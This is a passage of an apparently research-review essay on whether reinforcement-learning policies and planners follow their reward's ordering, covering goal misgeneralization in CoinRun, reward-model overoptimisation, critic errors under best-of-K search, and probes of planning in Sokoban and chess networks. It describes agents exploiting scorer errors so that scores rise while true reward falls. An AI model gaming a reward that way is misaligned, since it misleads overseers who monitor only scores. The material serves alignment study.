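On the walker task, the best extraction method scored almost twice as high as the worst, though both used the same value functions. Gradient-based extraction matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of the 16 combinations.

The policy that had learned from the value function also had a higher average score than best-of-K selection, which consulted the same value function for every action, in 13 combinations, with two ties and one lower score. One likely reason is that best-of-K can only choose among actions that the imitation policy proposes, whereas the gradient can lead to better actions outside the recordings.

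Weighted imitation can lose the value function's ordering, as the running example shows. If the recordings contain A, B and C many times in the starting policy's proportions, weighting each by the exponential of its advantage gives probabilities of 0.93, 0.06 and 0.01, which match the best penalised policy for β = 1. But a robot is rarely in exactly the same state twice, so the recordings usually contain only one action for each state. Because all the weights are positive, training makes that action more likely even if it was a bad one. A sufficiently flexible network could memorise every recorded action, and the weights would then have no effect. Even with less memorisation, a few actions with very large weights can dominate training and cause overfitting.

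Park and colleagues tested only tasks with continuous actions, such as motor movements. An agent with a short list of possible actions can skip extraction, as DQN does.

### States that training did not cover

Park and colleagues also found that policies often go wrong because they reach unfamiliar states. In six tasks, they let agents trained on recordings continue learning from new experience and measured how far each policy's actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: recorded states used in training, recorded states held out of training, and states the policy reached when it acted.

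In many of the tasks, more experience brought the policy closer to the expert only in the states it reached itself. Its errors on both sets of recorded states hardly changed, which suggests that the policy had already learned about as much as it could there from offline training. Its errors in the states it reached were also the best predictor of its performance. This measure of error is imperfect because a policy can choose actions that differ from the expert's but are equally good.

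Park and colleagues then tested two ways of using the value function in the new states. One adjusts each action slightly to raise its value, much like the gradient guidance for robots described earlier. The other keeps training the policy on the states it meets, without changing the value function. Both methods outperformed the original policy and best-of-K selection in many of the eight tasks, often by a wide margin. The value function was therefore still useful in many states where the policy had gone wrong. However, the original policies came from weighted imitation, so a better extraction method might have achieved some of the same gains during training.

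A value function can also fail in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the experimenters put it somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. The agent still avoided obstacles well but no longer pursued the coin.

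The critic had also learned to assign high values to the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues compared the values it gave to 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The values were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no noticeable difference.

To test whether the policy and the critic had made the same mistake, researchers replaced the wall at the end with one the agent could pass through. The critic gave its highest values to states just before the wall, so an agent following the critic would have stopped there or gone back. Instead, the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy seems to have learned to move right, while the critic learned to value being next to the wall.

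Training didn't force the actor and critic to agree in this situation. The agent could never pass the wall during training, so neither network was trained on states beyond it. PPO also uses the critic only to calculate advantages for sampled trajectories, where moving right was the same as approaching the wall.

Placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at going for it. But a small amount of variety isn't always enough. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. When the experimenters placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

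Sometimes the reward in training doesn't determine how the agent should rank new options. In another version of the maze, agents earned a reward for reaching a yellow line. When the experimenters then offered them a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training favoured shape over colour, even if the experimenters wanted the agents to choose by shape. We need to know what reward new options would earn before we can say that an agent has failed to extend the reward's ordering to them.

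### Better training or a different design

The four main studies test different senses of inheriting an ordering, and they suggest different remedies:

| Study | Sense tested | Would better training help? | Would choosing by a scorer help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Same full ranking | In part, but answers may get worse | Not tested |
| Gao and colleagues | Same top choice | Yes | Yes |
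| Park and colleagues | Same top choice, and extension to new states | Yes, with better extraction and more varied data | Often, but best-of-K usually did worse than a well-trained policy |
| Langosco and colleagues | Extension to new options | Yes, with more varied levels | Not with this critic |

Park and colleagues provide only indirect evidence about the top choice, because they measured how well the agents performed and not how the agents ranked actions.

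None of these studies found a policy that used a scorer on its own. Gao, Park and their colleagues added an external scorer, and the improvements show that the policies had been choosing differently from the scorer. The permeable-wall experiment is the most direct evidence on this sense of inheritance, because the policy and its critic favoured different actions and the agent followed the policy.

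Planning with the critic would help most in ALFWorld, where the critic ordered options better than the policy did, but one round of training achieved almost as much there. In CoinRun, an agent that planned with the critic would stop at the wall instead of running through it, but would still ignore the coin. Its ordering of states would be complete but would differ from the reward's.

Better training closed much of the gap in three of the studies, mainly by improving the agents' top choices. None of the studies showed that a policy could learn the full ranking without getting worse at its task. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this, and their model's answers got worse as its ranking improved. Training a policy to act well does little to correct its ranking of options it rarely picks, so even a very capable policy might order them differently from the reward.

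## Evidence on whether planners follow the reward's ordering

Planning with an inaccurate scorer, such as the CoinRun critic, does not make an agent follow the reward's ordering, and comparing more options can make the agent deviate from it further.

Suppose we add an option D to the running example, and D was absent from the scorer's training data. The scorer gives D a score of 11, but D's true reward is 1. The scores for A, B and C are still correct. The scorer's ordering is now D, A, B, C, which is complete and transitive but matches the reward's ordering on only three of the six pairs. An agent that scores all four options and picks the highest-scoring one will always choose D.

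### Why more candidates can lead to worse choices

An agent that uses best-of-K selection picks D only if D is among its candidates. If a share p of the policy's proposals are bad but score above everything else, the chance that K independent samples include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a critic misjudges each candidate independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance that it misjudges at least one is 47% for K = 64 candidates and 92% for K = 256. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (Singh, 2026) uses this counting argument to explain why best-of-K selection exposes a critic's errors.

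The table shows what happens if the starting policy proposes D 1% of the time, C 84% of the time, and A and B as often as before:

| K | Chance of picking D | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 4% | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 15% | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| 64 | 47% | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| 256 | 92% | 10.9 | 1.7 |

Selection helps at first because the scorer ranks A, B and C correctly and the agent rarely samples D. The true reward peaks at K = 17. From K = 112 onwards, the agent does worse than if it had taken its first sample. The average score rises throughout, so developers who monitored only the scores would not notice the problem.

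The argument depends on the bad option outscoring every good one. If the scorer gave D a score of 9 instead of 11, the agent would pick D only when A was missing from the sample, which becomes very unlikely as K grows. This change would raise the number of correctly ranked pairs only from three to four out of six, but a long search would almost always end in A instead of D.

Some planners may find overrated options faster than this formula implies. TD-MPC2 samples each new round of action sequences around the highest-scoring ones from the previous round, so a single overrated sequence can shift later candidates towards it.

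### Overoptimisation of reward models

*Overoptimisation* means choosing options by an imperfect scorer until the true reward falls. Measuring it with human judgements is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. It had 6 billion weights and compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each one, using best-of-K selection or PPO, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

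With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, the gain in gold score was close to

best-of-K: d × (a − b × d)

PPO: d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. In the first formula, a sets how fast the score rises at the start and b how soon the scorer's errors cancel the gain, which peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for K up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to K = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so the policy could move further before its gold score fell.

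Some scoring errors do not make the true reward fall. Suppose a scorer's estimate equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of score then brings half a point of true reward on average, so an option with a higher score still has a higher expected reward. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model keeps giving them higher scores beyond the point where length helps. Option D represents this kind of error.

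The PPO policies acted without the reward model, but its errors had already shaped them during training, so removing a reward model before deployment doesn't protect a policy from overoptimisation. Overoptimisation may also happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits policies trained directly on preference pairs, with a language model's judgements in place of the gold score.

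Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. In this comparison of only two sizes, the more capable policy did not exploit the reward model's errors more. The result may not hold for much more capable policies, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

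How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much data its reward model learned from. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labeled pairs. For each reward model, they tried values of K up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score.

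This peak grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only about 40%. With the smallest reward model, log M fitted the results almost as well, but M and √M fitted much worse. The benefit of more data therefore diminishes quickly under either logarithmic formula.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on how much any policy can gain. If the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

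gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2qM)))

where q is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain is limited by how far the policy moves from its starting point or by what the comparisons reveal about the relevant answers, whichever is smaller. Developers should therefore let the divergence grow in line with log(qM). The divergence for best-of-K is about log K − 1 when K is large, so K can grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Beyond that, extra candidates mainly give the scorer's errors more chances to decide the outcome. The experiments did not test this with human raters, and they imitated policy training by reweighting sampled answers.

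### Critics that learned a different comparison

A scorer can do very well at the task it was trained for and still rank options badly. Singh studied *contrastive critics*, which learn to distinguish goals a robot reached after taking an action from unrelated goals. They are trained to compare goals for a given action, but best-of-K selection uses them to choose among K actions for a given goal. A critic might score two actions similarly because both make it clear that the robot is heading for a door, even if one goes straight there and the other takes a detour.

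With perfect training, the standard version of the critic would also correctly rank actions by their value under the policy that collected the data. Singh tested how close trained critics come to this on eight simulated robot tasks. The critics scored the goal the robot had reached higher than an unrelated goal 96% to 100% of the time.

To check how well they ranked actions, Singh used a simpler problem with known values. The agent moves a point on a plane, and an action's value is minus the distance from its endpoint to the goal. The training data contained only short moves, inside a disk of radius 0.4. At test time, each critic chose from 256 candidates, 71% of which lay outside the disk. The best possible move was always inside it. Regret is the difference in value between the best candidate and the one the critic chose:

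| How the agent chose | Regret | Choices outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Critic trained on values | 0.08 | 1% |
| Random choice | 0.57 | 71% |
| Contrastive critic with bounded scores (cosine) | 0.64 | 60% |
| Contrastive critic with some value training | 0.86 | 78% |
| Contrastive critic with unbounded scores (raw) | 0.98 | 94% |

The raw critic was clearly worse than random choice. The cosine critic's regret varied too much between training runs to tell whether it was also worse. As the number of candidates, K, increased, all three contrastive critics chose actions with higher scores and lower true values, as the counting argument predicts. The critic trained on values stayed close to the best available choice even with 256 candidates, so a large K is not harmful in itself.

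Singh then tested which mattered more, the training method or the network's design, in a simulated maze with 64 candidates per decision. If we ignore ties, Singh's correlations convert to the following ranking accuracies, measured against a separate set of value functions:

| Training method | Simple network | More flexible network |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 71% | 73% |
| On values | 85% | 95% |

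Switching to value training improved the ranking more than switching to the more flexible network. However, this test favours value training, because the functions used to score the rankings were also trained on values. The problem where exact values are available doesn't have this bias.

Better rankings did not always lead to much better results. In Singh's maze experiment, a critic chose one action for the robot, which then followed the same policy regardless of which critic had chosen. The critic trained on values earned a higher return than the cosine critic, but its advantage over the raw critic was too small to detect. A single action may matter little if the policy can make up for it later. In the ALFWorld experiment described earlier, the critic chose every action and raised the win rate a lot, even though it ranked only 57% of pairs correctly.

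### Planning with inaccurate predictions

Even a planner with the exact reward function can misrank plans if it mispredicts their outcomes. Developers usually train a model of the environment to predict the next state as accurately as possible, but the planner uses it to find plans with high rewards. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) call this difference in aims *objective mismatch* in their paper *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

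One study trained 1,000 models for a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and measured how much reward a planner earned with each. The correlation between a model's accuracy and the planner's reward was 0.59 on data from expert behaviour, 0.34 on data from an agent that was still learning, and −0.06 on data spread across all possible states and actions. A model that is more accurate overall may be less accurate in the few states that decide the outcome.

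Lambert and colleagues then searched for small changes to one model's last layer that would lower the planner's reward without making the model less accurate on its validation data. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while validation accuracy improved slightly. The planner still used the same reward function, but the altered predictions changed which plans scored highest. Because this was a deliberate attack on one model, it shows that such errors are possible but not how common they are.

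Learned value functions can mislead a planner too. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries all the available actions without using the prior, and had the agent take the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed even when they replaced the learned model with the real simulator, so the learned value function caused the failure.

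In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with only five possible actions, a breadth-first agent that tried each action and took the one with the highest value did much worse than an agent that simply followed the policy prior. The breadth-first agent followed its value function's ordering more closely than ordinary MuZero does, and it performed worse as a result. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function makes larger errors on actions the policy rarely takes. In ALFWorld, choosing by value helped, but the critic chose only among actions the policy had proposed.

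MuZero's learned model has a similar weakness. In 2023, He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. In a sample of states, they compared the model's predicted rewards with the real ones for every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

In the two control tasks, models from early in training also made large errors when used to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies. A planner using such a model might reject a better plan because the model underrates it.

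He and colleagues tested how much the learned model could contribute on its own by removing the value function, estimating values from random actions played in the model, and giving every action the same prior. Planning then failed completely in Breakout and Lunar Lander. When they restored the learned prior, planning beat the prior alone in both control tasks but not in Breakout. This fits their finding that the prior steers the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate.

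If a trained agent's choices depend heavily on the prior, it may lose little by not planning. Hamrick and colleagues tested this on Atari games, simulated robots and puzzles, scaling scores so that 0 was a random policy and 100 was full MuZero. Searching before each move improved trained agents' scores by 7.4 points over using the prior alone. Increasing the search to 625 simulations, many more than in training, reduced scores to a median of 4.7 points below full MuZero. With the real simulator in place of the learned model, extra search raised the median score by only about 2 points.

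Planning mattered more during training than at test time. Agents that searched only during training reached 90% of full MuZero's performance, compared with 47% for agents that only looked one step ahead throughout. But search at test time helped a lot in Go and in a task where the agent swings a jointed pendulum upright.

He and colleagues found a larger benefit from planning. When MuZero planned with its value function, it did substantially better than its policy prior in all three environments. The difference may be because they measured performance throughout training, when the prior still had more to learn. They note that planning can add little once a policy is close to optimal. Both studies tested only MuZero, and newer planners may make smaller errors. EfficientTDMPC (2026), for example, averages over several models and planning horizons.

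### What the remedies do to the ordering

A scorer would be safe to optimise without limit if it ranked policies exactly as the true reward does. According to Aouad and colleagues, Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, apart from trivial exceptions, no other scorer is safe to optimise this way. Learned scorers rarely meet this standard, so developers try to reduce the harm from their errors.

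One remedy is to train several scorers, called an *ensemble*, and combine their scores. Suppose five scorers give D scores of 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19, but nearly agree on the other options. D's average is 11, so averaging leaves it in first place. A *pessimistic* rule uses each option's lowest score. If the lowest scores for A, B and C are 9.5, 7.5 and 2.5, the ordering becomes A, B, D, C, which ranks five of the six pairs correctly.

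This works only if the scorers disagree about D. If all five had learned the same mistake and scored D at 11, the lowest score would also be 11. Among the remedies, Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, whose title states that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Pessimism also penalises good options that the scorers are unsure about. An unfamiliar option with a true reward of 12 and the same five scores as D would rank below A and B.

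Taking the average or the lowest score gives each option a single number, so the ordering remains complete. If an agent instead ranked one option above another only when all five scorers agreed, it would have a preferential gap between A and D, like the one between answers rated separately for helpfulness and honesty. The planners described earlier combine their estimates into one number, so their ensembles do not create such gaps.

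Another remedy is to keep the agent close to its training data, for example with the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The table applies the formula for the best penalised policy to the scores that include D, using the starting policy from the best-of-K example as the reference policy:

| β | Order by probability | Chance of picking D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, C, B, D | 6% | 6.6 |
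| 1 | A, D, B, C | 20% | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | D, A, B, C | 94% | 1.6 |

A strong penalty keeps D last because the reference policy rarely picks it, but also puts B below C for the same reason. The policy with β = 1 earns the most reward but ranks fewer pairs correctly than the policy with β = 3. Developers who choose the best-performing penalty may therefore not get the most accurate ordering.

In PPO experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

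Developers can also lower the reward for plans that rely on unrealistic predictions. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train a policy in a learned model of the environment, along with a classifier that estimates the probability that a predicted transition is real. If this probability is C, the policy's reward for a step becomes approximately

log r + log(C / (1 − C))

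Suppose one step has a reward of 10, but the classifier assigns a probability C of only 1/6 that the step's predicted result is real. Its adjusted reward is 2.30 − 1.61 = 0.69. Another step has a reward of 4, and the classifier can't distinguish its predicted result from a real one, so C is 1/2. Its adjusted reward is 1.39, so it now ranks first.

The method trains the model and the policy with the same adjusted reward, which removes the objective mismatch. In the full version of the method, the total adjusted reward is a lower bound on the policy's real performance if the classifier is perfect. The policy still learns from a complete ordering, but that ordering depends on what the model can predict as well as on the original reward.

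These adjustments don't correct the scorer's mistake about D. Developers can correct it by collecting new comparisons that include the options the agent now chooses and retraining the scorer on them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for PPO by assuming that the constants a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Under these assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by b × d × log k. The estimate cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds, and the new comparisons do not reduce the effect of random noise in the scores.

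## Whether capable policies form an ordering without being built with one

Planning agents can depart from the reward's ordering even though they compare scores before acting. Conversely, a policy built without a scorer might develop one inside its own network, or come to choose as if it had one, because comparing outcomes is a good way to earn reward. If so, an agent's capability would matter more than its design in determining whether it orders outcomes.

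### Reward as a cause and reward as an aim

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued against one version of this idea in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. In his example, such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza than eat the pizza. The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

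Turner does not expect training to produce agents like this. He writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", meaning that it strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the computations active at those moments, which deal with rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out that pressing the button would also produce reward. But training has never strengthened computations that would lead it to press the button, so Turner expects it to carry on collecting rubbish.

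This claim is about how an ordering extends to new options. Suppose the reward is 2 for binning two bags, 1 for binning one bag, and 10 for pressing the button. Turner's robot ranks two bags above one, as the reward does, but it ranks the button last, while the reward ranks it first. The robot could match the reward on every option in training and still order two of these three pairs incorrectly.

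Turner responds to the objection that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward. He argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent can earn reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who care about other things. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best policy for its reward, but they require far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

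Turner qualifies the claim by accepting that reward can be an agent's aim, and that the choice of algorithm might affect whether it is. He also accepts that AIXI, an idealised agent that plans with unlimited computing power, maximises reward by definition. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, although he has since said that its lesson applies more widely than its analysis. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, because language models learn about reward from text before reward training starts, so training could strengthen existing computations about reward. He still predicts that ordinary reward training alone will not turn a model into a reward optimiser.

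### When a model-free method trains a learner

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, including model-free ones. The argument, given in a comment reproduced in the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, is that a model-free training method can produce a network that itself runs a different learning algorithm, and that this inner algorithm may optimise reward.

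Gwern's example is a slot machine with two arms, one of which pays. REINFORCE trains a simple network with no inputs until it always pulls the left arm. If the payoffs then swap, the network keeps pulling left until training slowly reverses what it learned. The same method can also train a recurrent network, which has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, on arms whose payoffs swap from time to time. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong arm a few times, then switches to the one that now pays, even though its weights stay fixed.

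Probability theory determines how many failures in a row a policy should tolerate before it changes arms. Suppose the better arm pays on 80% of pulls and the worse on 20%, and there is a 1% chance that they have just swapped. A failure on the arm it has been pulling is four times as likely if the arms have swapped. The odds of a swap start at 1 to 99, rise to 64 to 99 after three failures in a row, and reach 256 to 99 after four. The best policy therefore changes arms after the fourth failure. REINFORCE rewards a network for behaving this way, even though the algorithm contains no model of the arms.

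The recurrent network's choices follow the current reward's ordering, even when the rewards changed after training ended. But they don't show that the network contains a scorer. Gwern points out that developers could replace the network with a one-line rule that repeats the last action if recent rewards are high enough and otherwise switches. The rule would behave similarly without estimating the value of either arm.

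The example also depends on the agent receiving rewards, or clues about them, while it acts. A language model usually gets no reward signal while answering a question. It would have to infer from the question what would earn reward, and Gwern argues that training would encourage a network to do this too if its inputs contained the information. Gwern sees "no hard and fast distinction" between model-free and model-based methods, because the outcome also depends on the environment, the data and the amount of computing power.

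Turner and Gwern also disagree about whether AlphaZero optimises reward. Turner accepts that a system does so if most of its power comes from searching on an explicit reward. He says AlphaZero is different because its search relies on a value function that only learned from past rewards. Gwern answers that more search corrects the value function's errors. With enough search, every line of play reaches the end of the game, where AlphaZero uses the true result, so the value function merely saves time. Gwern also notes that when such programs are ahead, they give up pieces or territory to make victory more certain, which a program that valued pieces for their own sake would not do.

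Gwern's argument holds for unlimited search, but a search with limited compute from the middle of a chess game reaches few endings, so most of the scores it compares are the value function's estimates. The argument also doesn't apply to MuZero, because its search never uses the true result.

### Whether capable agents will plan for reward

In the same discussion, the cognitive neuroscientist Seth Herd grants that Turner's claim fits some AI systems, but expects it to fail for the highly capable ones that matter most for safety. He says such systems will predict the outcomes of their actions and choose the actions with the best ones, as people do for important decisions. He expects them to optimise for reward even more than people do, unless their developers take great care to prevent it.

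People are an awkward example of reward optimizers, because they sacrifice themselves for others and most say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a life of perfect experiences. "I think humans do optimize for reward, we just do it badly," Herd writes. On his account, people estimate future reward by roughly averaging a few striking outcomes. Someone considering the machine imagines their family's grief at losing them so vividly that it outweighs all the pleasant experiences. Herd thinks a more rational person would estimate more accurately and be more likely to enter.

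A participant in the discussion replies that some very rational people make the opposite choice when reward conflicts with what they care about. Herd's account can explain any single refusal as a poor estimate, so a useful test would be whether people refuse less often as their estimates improve. Herd says that his answer rests on theory and that he isn't sure how to test the claim in humans.

Herd says he is confident about agents that choose actions by the highest estimated sum of future rewards and estimate that sum fairly accurately. Capability accounts for the accuracy but not for the way of choosing, so his argument supports the capability view only if capable agents come to choose this way without anyone building them to. Researchers have looked for signs of this inside trained networks.

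### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Much of this research uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues used an actor-critic method to train a recurrent network called DRC to play Sokoban. DRC has no model of the environment and no search procedure. Its memory is a grid that matches the board, which it updates several times before each move.

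DRC solved 99% of test levels from the easiest set, compared with 84% for an agent with a built-in model for imagining futures. When Guez and colleagues made DRC stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, although it received no new information while it waited. They treat this benefit from extra thinking time as one mark of planning. They deliberately judged the agent only by its behaviour, without probing or editing its internal activity, so their results could not show whether it planned or used a large collection of rules of thumb.

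In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's internal activity, on a DRC agent. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes that saw only the board. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute.

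To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then edited the network's activity, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a comparison, they also added random patterns of similar size:

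| Edited layer | Agent walks the long way | With random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The network therefore represents a plan, and the plan affects what the agent does. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning also requires the agent to evaluate its plans. Their evidence that it does is a set of examples in which the probes first show an appealing but impossible route and then a longer one that works. They did not identify a number the network used to rate either route.

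Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, looked for a number representing the value of each plan. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as generating several plans and picking the one with the highest value. Their probe predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the activity that the probe read changed the agent's next action as intended in 49% of cases, or 82% if any new direction that didn't obviously trap the box counted as a success. But a probe for the value of each plan failed, and the levels that needed more thinking time were not the ones on which a standard search algorithm examined more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

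The same network sometimes walks in circles before touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When they trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, the agents replaced many of the circles with standing still. The network seems to have learned to give up a little reward for a better chance of finishing the level, which raises the expected return, without an identifiable estimate of either the reward lost or the chance of finishing.

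### A value that leaves out part of the reward

The later paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports something closer to a value. The network has 96 *channels*, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number on a square meant that the agent or a box would leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing the memory in the path channels cut the share of levels solved by 58 percentage points. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10 points, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.

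The network builds a route from both ends. Its first layers mark a few squares beside each box and each target, and its recurrent weights then extend these marks one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a dead-end route and erase it, so another route can take its place. When two routes leave a square in different directions, their channels suppress each other and only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

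Taufeeque and colleagues compare the numbers in the path channels to an action-value function. Targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network picks the direction with the larger number. They therefore call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal process, and say that its learned value function differs harmlessly from the training reward.

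Unlike the return, the numbers don't depend on a route's length. Suppose one route to a target takes 10 steps and another takes 14. With a penalty of 0.1 per step, the shorter route's return is 0.4 higher. The network usually takes the shorter route too, but only because that route connects the box to the target sooner and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers could exploit this timing to make the agent take the longer of two routes. If going down and then right takes as many steps as going right and then down, the reward ranks the routes equally, but the network's weights break the tie in favour of going down first.

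This agent's choices therefore mostly follow the reward's ranking of routes. Part of that ranking comes from how fast routes grow and isn't stored in any score. If developers removed the step penalty after training, the agent would still head for whichever route connected first. The numbers also compare only the directions out of one square, so they don't put whole plans on a common scale.

DRC does have a critic, which shares its layers with the policy and puts every board position on one scale. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably estimates value by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network forms its plan before it values the position, whereas a planning agent uses values to choose its plan.

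DRC's architecture suits puzzles on a grid. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a more ordinary network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with tree search. Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They chose puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to solve without considering later moves.

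A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues also replaced the network's activity on one square at a time with its activity from a slightly altered position. Replacing it on squares that mattered only for later moves in the line affected the network's choice of first move unusually strongly. Disabling parts of the network that carry information between these squares also damaged its play. Future moves therefore influence the current one, but the researchers did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

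*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the chess network it studied processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several sequences of moves. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. This is closer to a search, although a network can represent two lines of play without scoring either.

Look-ahead does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which the network's middle layers favour the right move but its final layers select another. It repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles to find out whether the look-ahead had failed or been overridden, and concludes that learned priors override it. MuZero's prior can have a similar effect on its search.

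Leela's network is also weak evidence that reward alone produces planning, because it learned by imitating the results of tree search, which is itself a form of planning. DRC learned from rewards without a planner's output to imitate.

### The same chess network trained on values or moves

If capability matters more than design, agents of similar ability should choose similarly whether or not they consult a scorer. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million chess games, had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate the positions and moves, and trained the same type of network in three ways. The first network learned to predict the value of each legal move, and its agent played the highest-valued move. The second learned to predict the value of a position, and its agent compared the positions each move would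 lead to. The third learned to output Stockfish's preferred move directly, so its agent consulted no scorer.

The agent with move values solved more chess puzzles, agreed with Stockfish's choice more often and ranked the legal moves more accurately. But because each position has many legal moves, the same games gave it about 15 billion training examples, compared with about 530 million for each of the other two agents. When all three trained on the same number of examples, most of the difference disappeared.

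This supports the capability view for the top choice. A network that outputs moves can play about as well as one that scores them, given equal data. This evidence doesn't extend to the full ranking, because examples that record only the best move, like the critic's labels in ALFWorld, don't show how the other moves rank.

None of these networks learned from reward, and Stockfish's evaluations supplied the values, so the experiment compares ways of copying an expert. It still shows that an effect of the amount of information in the training data can be mistaken for an effect of design.

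### What a general agent must know about its world

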